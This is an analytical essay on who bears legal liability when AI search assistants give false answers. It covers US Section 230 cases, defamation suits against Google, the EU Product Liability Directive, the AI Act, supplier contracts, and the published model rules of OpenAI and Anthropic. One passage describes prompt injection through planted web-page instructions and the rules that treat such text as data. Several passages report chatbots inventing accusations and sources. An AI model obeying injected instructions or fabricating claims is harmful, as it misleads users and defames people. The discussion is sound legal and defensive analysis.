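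Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* sets out three conditions for Section 230 protection. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. A defamation suit over AI search will usually satisfy the first two, so the dispute is about the third. That condition is harder to satisfy because the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information as a content provider.

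The argument for protecting a paraphrase is that the law refers to information, not wording. If the broker wrote "You have 90 days to file a claim" and the assistant writes "The filing deadline is 90 days", the broker supplied everything in the sentence that could be false. It would be strange if a service lost its protection by changing the word order. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* supports a broad reading by citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which compared a recommendation algorithm to a pipe that carries other people's content regardless of what it is. The comparison is of limited use because *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism and did not interpret Section 230, and the algorithm there recommended posts without rewriting them.

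Opponents reply that a generator writes sentences nobody has written before, which makes its operator at least partly responsible for them. According to Reason, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover chatbots' output. His opinion is informative but does not bind courts, which interpret the text Congress passed. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman, who represents a plaintiff suing Google, also argues against protection.

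A recent decision about advertising supports the opponents. Fraudsters had used a Meta tool that expands advertisers' drafts to promote investments with impossible returns. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the fraudsters' drafts, but still considered the language Meta's creation. The plaintiffs lost for other reasons. The post suggests that, under the ruling, a service would be protected when it repeats material from its index word for word, but not when it produces something new.

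That line is easy to apply when the assistant quotes the broker's sentence, which would be safe, or invents a deadline, which would not. Paraphrases are harder. If the broker wrote "Some insurers allow 90 days" and the assistant writes "You have 90 days", every important word has a source, but the generator has made a true claim false by leaving out a qualification. It is hard to see why Section 230 should cover that. A faithful paraphrase of a false page is the best remaining candidate for protection. To tell whether the falsehood came from the page or the paraphrase, a court would need the passage that the generator received, which the deployer may not have kept or may never have seen.

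The question was still unsettled in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not relied on Section 230 in a case over its product. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a law to exclude generative AI from the protection. Supporters of immunity could argue that his proposal implies the protection already applies, though Hawley may only have wanted to remove doubt. By July 2026, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) described courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal.

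### Starbuck v. Google

Baughman's client is Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist who sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) summarises his allegations, which the court had to accept as true at this stage. In December 2023 he complained publicly that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but two months later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. In the summer of 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department.

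The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools made after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had been involved in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the AI invented all of this, along with the sources it cited. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Bard, but Google had merged Bard into Gemini 18 months before the first of these statements.

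Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not said who received the statements and had not described the kind of damage required in Tennessee, where he lives. It also denied actual malice. A public figure suing for defamation in the United States must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google also relied on its warnings that AI output can be wrong, and on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI had won in 2025 partly because of such warnings. The opinion does not mention Section 230.

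Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three grounds on 24 July 2026. At this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could conceivably succeed, so she let through some allegations that will be hard to prove. The AI itself produced the figure of 2,843,917 people who had received falsehoods about Starbuck and an "admission" that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him, and it may have invented both, as it invented crimes. The letters could be much better evidence, since they predate all 22 statements and may show that Google knew of the problem, but the judge had not seen them. She also noted that courts have accepted invented sources as a sign of actual malice.

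She left open, until the parties exchange evidence, who received the statements, what warnings they saw, and whether the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false. She took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for this motion that it can. *Walters* did not help Google because the Georgia court had decided it only after seeing the evidence. No later ruling in Starbuck's case had become public by early December 2026.

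The decision therefore does not address whether an answer built from retrieved text is someone else's information. Google may still raise Section 230, since a defendant need not put every defence into its first motion. But the case would be a poor test of the search-result view, because if the AI invented its sources, there is no author to whom Google could pass the responsibility.

### Quotations, links and claims found in no source

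The search-result view is most convincing when the operator adds the least. A list of links with short extracts clearly shows what other people have written. So does an answer that quotes the broker's sentence in full, names the broker and links to the page. The reader can see whose claim it is, and the broker can correct it. A deployer could design its assistant to show passages instead of composing answers, though this would be somewhat less convenient.

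Notice also works better for links than for generated text. A link stays the same until someone removes it, so an operator that receives a complaint knows what to take down. Google's software writes a new AI answer for every query, and LG Berlin II observed that nobody can reliably reproduce these answers. SKW Schwarz explain that switching off one answer did not satisfy the Munich court because similar text could appear again at any time.

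James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google for defamation over its AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained to Google several times from May 2025 after an overview described him as serving a life sentence, and that Google apologised privately. His complaint alleges that an overview repeated this claim in June 2026, and that others that summer and autumn described him as a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google argued its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from reading overviews as statements of fact. In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations are true.

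After the Munich ruling, a Google spokesperson told reporters that AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web" (quoted in Security Management). When an overview does reflect that information, an author can answer for the claim. The first overview about Keene cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, but he says the article contained no such claim. If he is right, Wikipedia's editors have nothing to correct, and he can ask only Google for a correction.

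## The view that suppliers of retrieval parts should answer for them

Google found the pages and wrote the overviews that James Keene complained about, so he had only one company to pursue. An insurer that rents web search can point to a second company, the search supplier, which chose the pages that the generator read. The supplier knows how its service crawls the web and ranks pages, when it refreshes its copies and what it changed last week, while the insurer sees little more than a list of links. The supplier can also fix a fault once for all its customers, whereas a word filter like Aesthetify's protects a single website.

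Suppose, with invented figures, that a ranking fault causes three wrong answers a year at each of a search service's 2,000 customers, and that each wrong answer costs someone €500. The fault costs €3 million a year. A €200,000 repair would be worthwhile, but no customer has more than €1,500 a year at stake, so none would pay for it. The supplier will pay only if it bears some of the losses or fears that customers will notice the fault and leave.

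The argument for holding suppliers responsible is strongest for faults in the part that all customers share. A supplier usually doesn't know that one customer answers questions about filing deadlines, or how much harm a mistake there could do. If suppliers had to answer for mistakes in every such use, they would charge more or prohibit the riskier uses.

A supplier can end up paying in two ways. The injured person can sue it directly, or the deployer can compensate that person and then recover the money from the supplier, which lawyers call recourse. EU law on defective products allows both for some kinds of harm. For other kinds, the deployer depends largely on its contract with the supplier.

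### Retrieval parts under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive that left doubt about whether software was a product. Member states must put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that reach the market or go into service from that day. The original wording, "after 9 December 2026", excluded that day until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December.

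An assistant that the insurer launched in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules, unless a later change is so substantial that the law treats the result as a new product. Where no more specific safety rules apply, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new danger or increase an existing one. A routine update would not meet this test, but replacing the embedding model could if it made dangerous answers more likely and nobody had planned for it.

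Under the Directive, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so the insurer is the manufacturer of its assistant even if it wrote none of the code. A component can be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. One of the Directive's examples is continuously supplying traffic data to a navigation system, which closely resembles supplying web pages to an assistant. Internet access does not count as a related service. A search company might liken itself to an internet provider, although it selects what it delivers rather than delivering whatever the user requests.

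If a defective component makes a product defective, an injured person can claim compensation from the makers of both, provided that the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to this. She can demand the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can seek recourse against the other under national law. Neither can limit its liability to her by contract. If the component's maker is outside the EU, she can also claim from its importer or authorised representative.

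The supplier is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions, for instance because the insurer set *k* to 1 and so excluded a passage with an essential warning. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's launch, but not if the defect came from software updates or a related service within its control. An attacker's contribution does not reduce the liability of a company whose product was defective, for example because it had a security hole.

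The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the insurer builds its assistant on an embedding model that volunteers put on a public site, it may have to pay for a defect in the model while the volunteers owe nothing. Small companies that sell software get weaker protection. They remain liable to the injured person, but can agree in advance with the deployer that it will not recover the compensation from them.

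The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier. Once she has made her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The Directive gives the example of claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

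The Directive requires the defendant to disclose evidence but leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. A claimant who sues only the insurer may therefore never see the search company's ranking records.

### Lost money and lost reputation

The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used professionally, and companies cannot claim for their own losses. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves to support a claim, and lost reputation is not covered.

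The flooded customer therefore has no claim under the Directive. Water had already damaged her kitchen before she asked her question, and the wrong answer cost her only the insurance payment. Jake Moffatt, who lost money on his air fare, would have had no claim either. Nor would the Munich publishers, which are companies and complained about harm to their reputation. The Directive leaves other national law in place, so the customer can still sue the insurer under her contract. She has no contract with the search company, and courts in many countries are reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss.

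The outcome could be different if she asked whether she could switch the kitchen's electricity back on. Suppose the search service misses a clear warning to wait for an electrician and returns a page about a flooded garden. The assistant tells her to go ahead, and she gets an electric shock. She could sue the insurer and the search company together, ask for their records and claim her medical costs from either. Both would probably argue that information is not a product under the Directive. That argument is strongest when the source itself is wrong.

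### Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act places different duties on suppliers, mainly to share information. The insurer runs its assistant under its own name, so it is probably a "provider" under the Act. The Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system.

Under *Article 25*, another company takes over a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. High-risk uses include assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, so an insurer that bought a help-desk assistant and began pricing individuals' health policies with it would become the provider of a high-risk system. A company that replaced the retriever in a system that was already high-risk would also become its provider if the original provider had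 not planned for the change and the change affected compliance with the Act.

The original provider must then help the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It avoids this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, a sentence any supplier can easily add to its terms.

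The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement would cover a rented search service or a hosted index. It would not cover most parts offered publicly under a free and open-source licence, although general-purpose AI models remain covered. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools, services and components.

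In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended Article 25 and added breaches of both duties to the list of offences that carry fines. It also postponed both duties. Article 25 will apply to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as health insurance pricing, from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

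An assistant that explains filing deadlines for home insurance is unlikely to be high-risk, so Article 25 would probably not help the flooded customer. Even for a high-risk system, the article gives the provider information but does not compensate the person harmed. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a regulation think tank, says that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. For example, a company that hosts an index may rent its embedding model from another company, and the insurer may have a contract only with the consultancy that put the parts together. It is then unclear how the insurer would get information about the embedding model.

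### What suppliers' contracts offer

Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) govern a service that supplies web results to AI assistants. Separate Microsoft terms apply to customers who use it through an enterprise product such as Azure Foundry. Google's equivalent service is Grounding with Google Search. The developer Takaaki Kakei has published extracts from its late-2025 terms, and a log by Google (2026) lists later changes.

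| | Microsoft, standard terms | Microsoft, enterprise terms | Google, search grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and liability | No warranty of accuracy; liability capped at 12 months' fees | Left to the customer's main contract | Left to the general cloud contract, which caps liability |
| Indemnity | Microsoft defends intellectual property claims; the customer defends Microsoft if its use harms others | Left to the main contract | Left to the general cloud contract |
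| Storage by the customer | Prohibited | Only as part of the customer's own work; no database of results | In late 2025, text without links: 30 days to improve its display, six months in a user's chat history |
| The supplier's own records | May include questions, times and results | May include questions, times and results | In late 2025, questions and answers for 30 days; Google logs less since February 2026 |
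| Notice of changes | "Commercially reasonable efforts" to announce material changes | Changes to the terms follow the main contract | Public log of changes to the terms |

Microsoft's standard terms almost reverse the recourse that the Directive provides for. If the woman who got the electric shock sued Microsoft and won, Microsoft could demand that the insurer, as its customer, pay the judgment, because customers must defend Microsoft against claims that their use of the service harmed someone. The Directive prevents a company from using such a clause against the injured person, but leaves recourse between companies to national law. It expressly allows small software companies to agree a waiver of recourse with their customers. One could infer that a company of Microsoft's size may not agree such a waiver, but the Directive does not settle the point. A European customer would also have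 to argue the point in London, under English law.

The cap on liability matters even when the harm is purely financial. If the insurer paid, say, €3,000 for searches in a year, it could recover at most that amount, even if one wrong deadline obliged it to pay for a €20,000 kitchen. The terms also exclude indirect losses, which Microsoft could argue include compensation the insurer pays its own customers.

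Suppliers have a reasonable case for some limit on their liability. Anthropic charges one cent per search, so a single award of $20,000 would equal the revenue from two million searches. A supplier could offer a higher cap for a higher price. A large insurer might be able to negotiate one, but a dental practice that accepts standard terms online cannot.

Both sets of Microsoft terms also prohibit any use in which a failure could lead to death, serious injury or severe physical damage, which are among the harms the Directive covers. Microsoft could therefore argue that using an assistant to give advice about electricity was a misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. The argument might fail, because under the Directive manufacturers should allow for foreseeable misuse, and people with flooded kitchens predictably ask about electricity.

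The enterprise terms restrict testing, which weakens the usual reply that deployers should choose their suppliers carefully. They allow a customer to use the service to test its own product, but prohibit using the results to evaluate any AI model or any service that the customer may offer. An insurer that wants to measure how often the search returns outdated deadlines cannot be sure which clause applies. The terms also require the customer to show a visible sign that users are receiving an internet search result, which makes it easier for both companies to argue that the answer is only a search result.

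### Records that disappear before a claim

A claimant under the Directive has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Retrieval records can disappear much sooner. The flooded customer filed her claim with the insurer on day 52. If she had asked her question on the first day and the assistant had used Google's search under the late-2025 terms, Google's 30-day copy would have expired about three weeks earlier.

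The insurer could have kept the answer in her chat history for six months, but not the links to its sources. The terms allowed this storage only so that she could reread her conversation, which leaves the insurer little room to investigate. In April 2026 Google widened the right to store results, but only for customers who use Gemini Enterprise through Google's own interface.

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit the customer from archiving any results. The enterprise terms are looser, and Microsoft lets developers keep an assistant's answer and its links in the conversation record on its platform. But an investigator would want to search all past results for the same wrong deadline, and a collection that allowed this could count as a prohibited database.

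The supplier's own records may not provide the missing evidence. Microsoft removes customer identifiers from the queries that Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants, sends to Bing, so it could not pick out the insurer's queries afterwards. Google offers a version of its search that keeps no customer data, which its *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes as suitable for finance and healthcare. There are good reasons to keep customers' questions about illnesses and debts out of a search company's logs, but an insurer that chooses the more private service gives up evidence it may need later.

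Missing records are likely to hurt the insurer more than an injured customer. The Directive's presumptions can help the customer if technical complexity makes a defect hard to prove. But an insurer that has compensated her and then sues the search company depends on national rules of proof, and may have no retrieval log to show what the search returned.

### Whether a real page can be a defective result

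Suppliers can answer many of these claims by arguing that a retriever has done its job if it returns a real page that is relevant to the question. Nothing malfunctioned when embedding model B ranked the withdrawn booklet first, since the booklet did contain the 90-day deadline and was the closest match to the question. The supplier had promised to find similar text, and the insurer had left the old booklet in the corpus.

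The Directive partly supports this reply. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, which is a different test from whether it works well. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the insurer cannot prove a defect in model B just by showing that model A would have ranked the current booklet first.

But a fault in the service can also make a real page the wrong result. The index may still contain the old version of a page that its owner corrected weeks ago, an update may have made the ranking ignore dates, or someone may have tampered with it. Similarly, a navigation service is faulty if it still shows a road as open a month after it closed, even though the road was once open.

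Courts must also consider how a supplier presents its product. Google recommends its enterprise search for "highly-regulated industries", so a bank or hospital can reasonably expect more protection against outdated pages than a general web search offers. But if a broker published a wrong deadline yesterday and the search service fetched that page correctly today, it is hard to find a defect in the service.

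Ranking errors are harder to judge. Every retriever misses some relevant passages, so the insurer could not prove a defect merely by showing that the 30-day clause ranked eleventh when *k* was 10. It would have to show that the service missed relevant passages more often than a buyer could reasonably expect. An agreed error rate, which the insurer could test before buying, would make this much easier to prove, but Microsoft's standard terms exclude any service level agreement.

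## The view that model developers should build models that weigh their sources

Supporters of this view think model developers should train their models to weigh sources, whatever retriever a deployer connects. A search service can work as promised and still return a broker's page with the wrong deadline. The generator is then the last part of the system that could keep "90 days" from reaching the customer. If the search also returns the insurer's current booklet, the generator can follow the booklet, or give both figures and tell the customer to check her policy.

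Their main argument is that training a model to weigh its sources may cost less than having every deployer check its own. One model can serve thousands of deployers, each with a retriever and a corpus that the model's developer never sees. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 businesses build assistants on the same model, and that each would have to spend €2,000 to check for outdated or contradictory passages, or €20 million in total. If the developer could train the model to make the same check for €5 million, every assistant would benefit, including those whose deployers would never have spent the €2,000. Lawyers who study the economics of accidents call whoever can prevent a harm for the least money the "cheapest cost avoider", and many of them argue that this party should bear the loss.

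A search supplier can also repair a fault for all its customers at once, but a deployer loses the benefit when it switches to another service. If the generator itself is trained to read sources carefully, the deployer keeps the benefit when it changes retrievers. Such training would also help the dental practice that doesn't know which embedding model its chatbot uses. But the comparison of costs holds only if training can reliably produce this habit, and if a general habit works as well as a check designed for one insurer's booklets.

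Careful reading would catch some faults much more easily than others. If the retriever returns a passage about travel claims, the word "travel" may be enough to show that it doesn't apply to a flooded kitchen. Advice to switch the electricity back on in a flooded room contradicts safety advice that appears many times in a model's training data. But 90 days is an ordinary deadline, so general knowledge cannot show that it is wrong for this policy. The case for making developers responsible is therefore stronger for dangerous advice than for wrong figures.

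### Published rules from OpenAI and Anthropic

Two large developers have published long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from the "developer" (OpenAI's word for a customer that builds on its models, here the insurer), then the user's. Quoted text, search results and other tool outputs have no authority by default. If a web page contains an instruction for language models to add a certain link to their answers, the model should treat the instruction as information about the page and leave the link out.

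The rule is a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. It does little about false statements. A false statement such as "You have 90 days to file a claim" contains no instructions, so a model can obey the rule completely and still repeat the wrong deadline. OpenAI calls the rule "Ignore untrusted data by default", which sounds broader than it is, since a model that ignored retrieved data could not answer from it.

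A deployer can give retrieved text more authority by saying so in its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition also clarified that a tool's output can have implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding assistant should normally follow instructions in a project's README file. The model should consider where such instructions came from, and OpenAI adds that "a random web page should not be trusted at all". That warning is about following a page's instructions, but the same caution would make sense for its facts.

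Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it wants its models to answer factual questions from reliable sources, and to search further, hedge or admit ignorance when they aren't confident enough. It suggests hedges such as "if my sources are correct". It also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, "90 days, if this booklet is current" is better than a plain "90 days", but sending the customer to staff would have been better still.

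The rules on facts are easier to override. Deployers and users can set aside the rules on accuracy and objectivity with an explicit instruction, and context alone can override the guideline on expressing uncertainty. OpenAI published further editions in December 2025 and August 2026, and its notes on them mention no change to the rule on untrusted data. The August edition clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". A premise is usually something a user assumes when asking a question, so this may not help with a false sentence in a retrieved page.

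Anthropic's rules are more direct about unreliable sources. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) classes documents, search results and tool outputs as "conversational inputs" and, like OpenAI's rules, treats any instructions inside them only as information. Claude, Anthropic's model, may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". This skepticism applies to a page's claims as well as its instructions. But the passage does not define an unreliable website, and the insurer's own withdrawn booklet would hardly look like one.

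The vagueness is partly deliberate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules because it can adapt to unforeseen situations, and they accept that this makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. Relying on judgment also makes responsibility harder to establish. If Claude repeated the broker's deadline, the customer would struggle to show that "appropriate" scepticism required a different answer. Anthropic has said it might write more specific guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, which could give her a clearer standard.

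### Published aims and legal duties

Neither company promises that its models already behave this way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually no more than three months ahead of the present. It adds that training can lag behind the Spec and can never cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in a new setting. An unfamiliar retriever with an unfamiliar corpus could easily be such a setting. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match their ideals.

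Anthropic's guidelines for Claude describe the company as "ultimately responsible" for Claude, which supporters of this view might quote. Under the same guidelines, however, deployers who accept Anthropic's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. Both statements explain how much Claude should trust each party, but they do not settle who is liable when an answer is wrong.

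The published aims could still matter in a claim for physical harm under the Product Liability Directive. The generator is a component of the assistant, and courts consider how its maker presents it. The woman who got an electric shock could argue that the company led people to expect scepticism towards unreliable websites by publishing that as an aim. The company would reply that it also published a warning about shortcomings.

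The EU's AI Act mainly requires developers of general-purpose models to provide information. Under Article 53, they must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must enable these companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own obligations under the Act, though developers may protect their trade secrets. This duty has applied to newly released models since August 2025. It does not apply to free and open-source models whose weights and basic documentation are public, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

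Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of inputs, information about the training data and, where applicable, how the model interacts with outside hardware or software. A retriever is outside software, so the last item arguably covers it. But a developer could probably satisfy that item by explaining the format in which its model accepts search results. Nothing on the list expressly requires the developer to measure how often the model repeats a false passage.

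The general duty to explain limitations may go further. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model often repeats a false passage even when a correct one appears beside it. An insurer could hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing this. But the Act does not mention such tests, and a developer that disclosed the weakness would have no duty under Article 53 to fix it. The insurer would then have to decide whether to use the model anyway, which moves some of the responsibility back to the insurer.

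### Passages without an origin

Critics object that a generator often cannot weigh its sources because it isn't told what they are. Software that splits a booklet into passages may drop the title, the date and the notice that a newer edition has replaced it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely has information about safeguards elsewhere. If *k* is 1 and the generator receives only "You have 90 days to file a claim", even a careful human given the same text would have no particular reason to doubt it.

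Supporters reply that developers can ask deployers for the missing information and train models to use it. OpenAI already recommends that deployers give the model enough information about each tool to judge how trustworthy it is. It also strongly advises them to put untrusted text in specially marked blocks, or in a structured format such as JSON, because a model may otherwise have extreme difficulty telling that text from the deployer's instructions. An insurer, for example, could label every passage with its source, its date and whether the policy is still in force.

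This is good advice, but it weakens the original argument. Building models that weigh their sources is meant to protect the customers of deployers that do nothing, and those deployers won't label their passages. If an insurer's software pastes passages unmarked into its own instructions, the model may even give the withdrawn booklet the same authority as the insurer's own words. Labels can also be wrong. If the staff have filed the old booklet as "Home policy, current", a model that weighs its sources is more likely to rely on the 90-day figure than one that ignores labels.

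Sometimes the developer knows where the text came from because it supplied the index. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that in November 2026 OpenAI offered healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated medical evidence index and return cited findings. A developer that supplies the index can check what enters it and label each passage, so it has no good excuse for failing to mark outdated treatment guidelines for its model.

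### Deployers' own documents and the cost of doubt

Deployers often have good reasons to want the generator to rely on their documents. If the insurer cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 last month, the new booklet will contradict older pages on the web and perhaps the generator's training data as well. A generator that followed the majority of its sources would give the wrong answer. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to follow a deployer's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, such as an airline's instruction not to discuss the weather. An insurer's reason for wanting its assistant to rely on its policy booklets is much more obvious.

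A model that weighs its sources can still favor the deployer's over the web. The insurer can instruct the model to treat its booklets as authoritative on its policies, and it then has little reason to blame the developer if a booklet is wrong. The model could still point out that two of the booklets disagree. The case is harder when a deployer mixes its own files with web results and gives no such instruction, because the developer has to choose a default without knowing which sources the deployer would vouch for.

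A default also spreads the developer's mistakes. If a model learned in training to favour large publishers over small ones, thousands of assistants built on it would all discount a specialist broker's correct page. If deployers each wrote their own checks, their mistakes would differ, and a customer who asked two assistants would be more likely to notice an error.

Too much doubt would defeat the purpose of retrieval. Askell and colleagues consider the risk that Claude is overly cautious as real as the risk that it is harmful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 answers rest on a wrong passage. A more sceptical model flags 6 of those 10 for staff to check, but also flags 50 of the 990 correct answers. If a wrong deadline costs a customer €500 and an unnecessary check costs €5, flagging saves €3,000 and wastes €250. For an assistant that answers questions about opening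 hours, where a mistake costs perhaps €10, the same flagging saves €60 and wastes €250.

The right amount of doubt therefore depends on the use, which the deployer usually knows and the developer usually doesn't. This favours a cautious default that deployers can relax, particularly for questions about health, money or legal deadlines, where the stakes are often clear from the question alone. For example, the answer clearly matters when a customer asks how long she has to file an insurance claim, even if the insurer never told the model so. OpenAI similarly tells its models to express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could have serious consequences.

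## Whether blame shifts when the false claim was already in the source

A generator that assesses its sources can still repeat a false claim, such as the 90-day deadline on the broker's page, if nothing about the page looks wrong. The Munich ruling against Google gives little guidance when the generator repeats the claim accurately and links to the page, because that ruling relied above all on claims that none of the linked pages contained.

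Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that users can hardly check a made-up statement, because no link goes with it. But a customer who follows the link to the broker's page will find the error confirmed. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the developers of GopherCite, an early system that quoted evidence for its answers, warned in 2022 that a claim can have evidence behind it and still be untrue.

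### Repeating a false accusation

The law on repeating false claims is clearest for defamation. Suppose a blogger falsely writes that an insurance broker steals clients' premiums, and an assistant repeats it. Under American common law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, so the broker could sue the blogger, the assistant's deployer or both.

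He would still have to prove fault, which for a private person usually means at least carelessness. A deployer has a better defense if its assistant accurately repeated a respectable-looking page than if the assistant made the accusation up. Many states also protect a newspaper that reprints a reputable news agency's report without substantial change and with no reason to doubt it. That protection fits a deployer less well, because a news agency employs people to check its reports, while a search service ranks pages that nobody may have checked, and a generator usually changes the wording.

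Section 230 removes much of this liability online. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the statute protected a woman who had posted someone else's allegedly defamatory article to internet newsgroups. It therefore probably protects both a deployer that shows the blogger's sentence word for word and the supplier that found it, leaving the broker able to sue only the blogger. It is still unsettled whether a faithful paraphrase gets the same protection.

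German law gives less protection to people who repeat false claims. Section 186 of the Criminal Code and section 824 of the Civil Code both cover anyone who "asserts or disseminates" a damaging untruth. Courts treat a statement as a person's own if that person adopts it, for instance by including it in their own account without distancing themselves from it. Someone who merely passes it on is better protected, particularly if there is a serious public interest in the report. Under section 824, a person who didn't know the statement was untrue owes no damages if they or their audience had a legitimate interest in it.

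If the publishers in Munich had found the accusations on a linked page, two of the court's reasons would have been much weaker, because somebody else would have made the claims and the publishers could have sued that person. But the overview would still have opened with "Yes" and ended with advice on what to do, and a court could treat that as adopting the claims. A supplier that only returns a ranked list of pages is closer to an ordinary search engine and would normally have to act only after a complaint, while the blogger is liable in all of these cases.

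### Naming the source in the answer

An assistant can state a claim as fact or attribute it, as in "According to one blog, the broker steals premiums". Under the American rule, attribution alone does not protect the person who repeats an accusation, because the audience may believe it anyway. Exceptions include fair and accurate reports of court proceedings. In Germany, attribution helps if the speaker makes a real effort to distance themselves from the claim. An answer that named the blog and then told readers how to avoid the broker's fraud would not put much distance between the assistant and the accusation.

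Attribution can matter more when the false claim is a wrong deadline rather than a defamatory statement, because the customer's case against the insurer depends partly on whether she could reasonably rely on the answer. She can rely on "You have 90 days" in the insurer's own chat window. If the chat instead says "A broker's website gives 90 days, but check your policy", she has a reason to look further, although that would be a strange answer from the company that wrote the policy.

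The attribution itself may be false. In July 2026 National Public Radio (NPR) and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots about stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that when Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. A reader who relied on this attribution would have complained to *Le Point*, which was itself a victim of the forgery.

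### Whether wrong information is a defective product

For physical injuries in the EU, the key text is recital 13 of the Product Liability Directive, which states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but do not create rules of their own.

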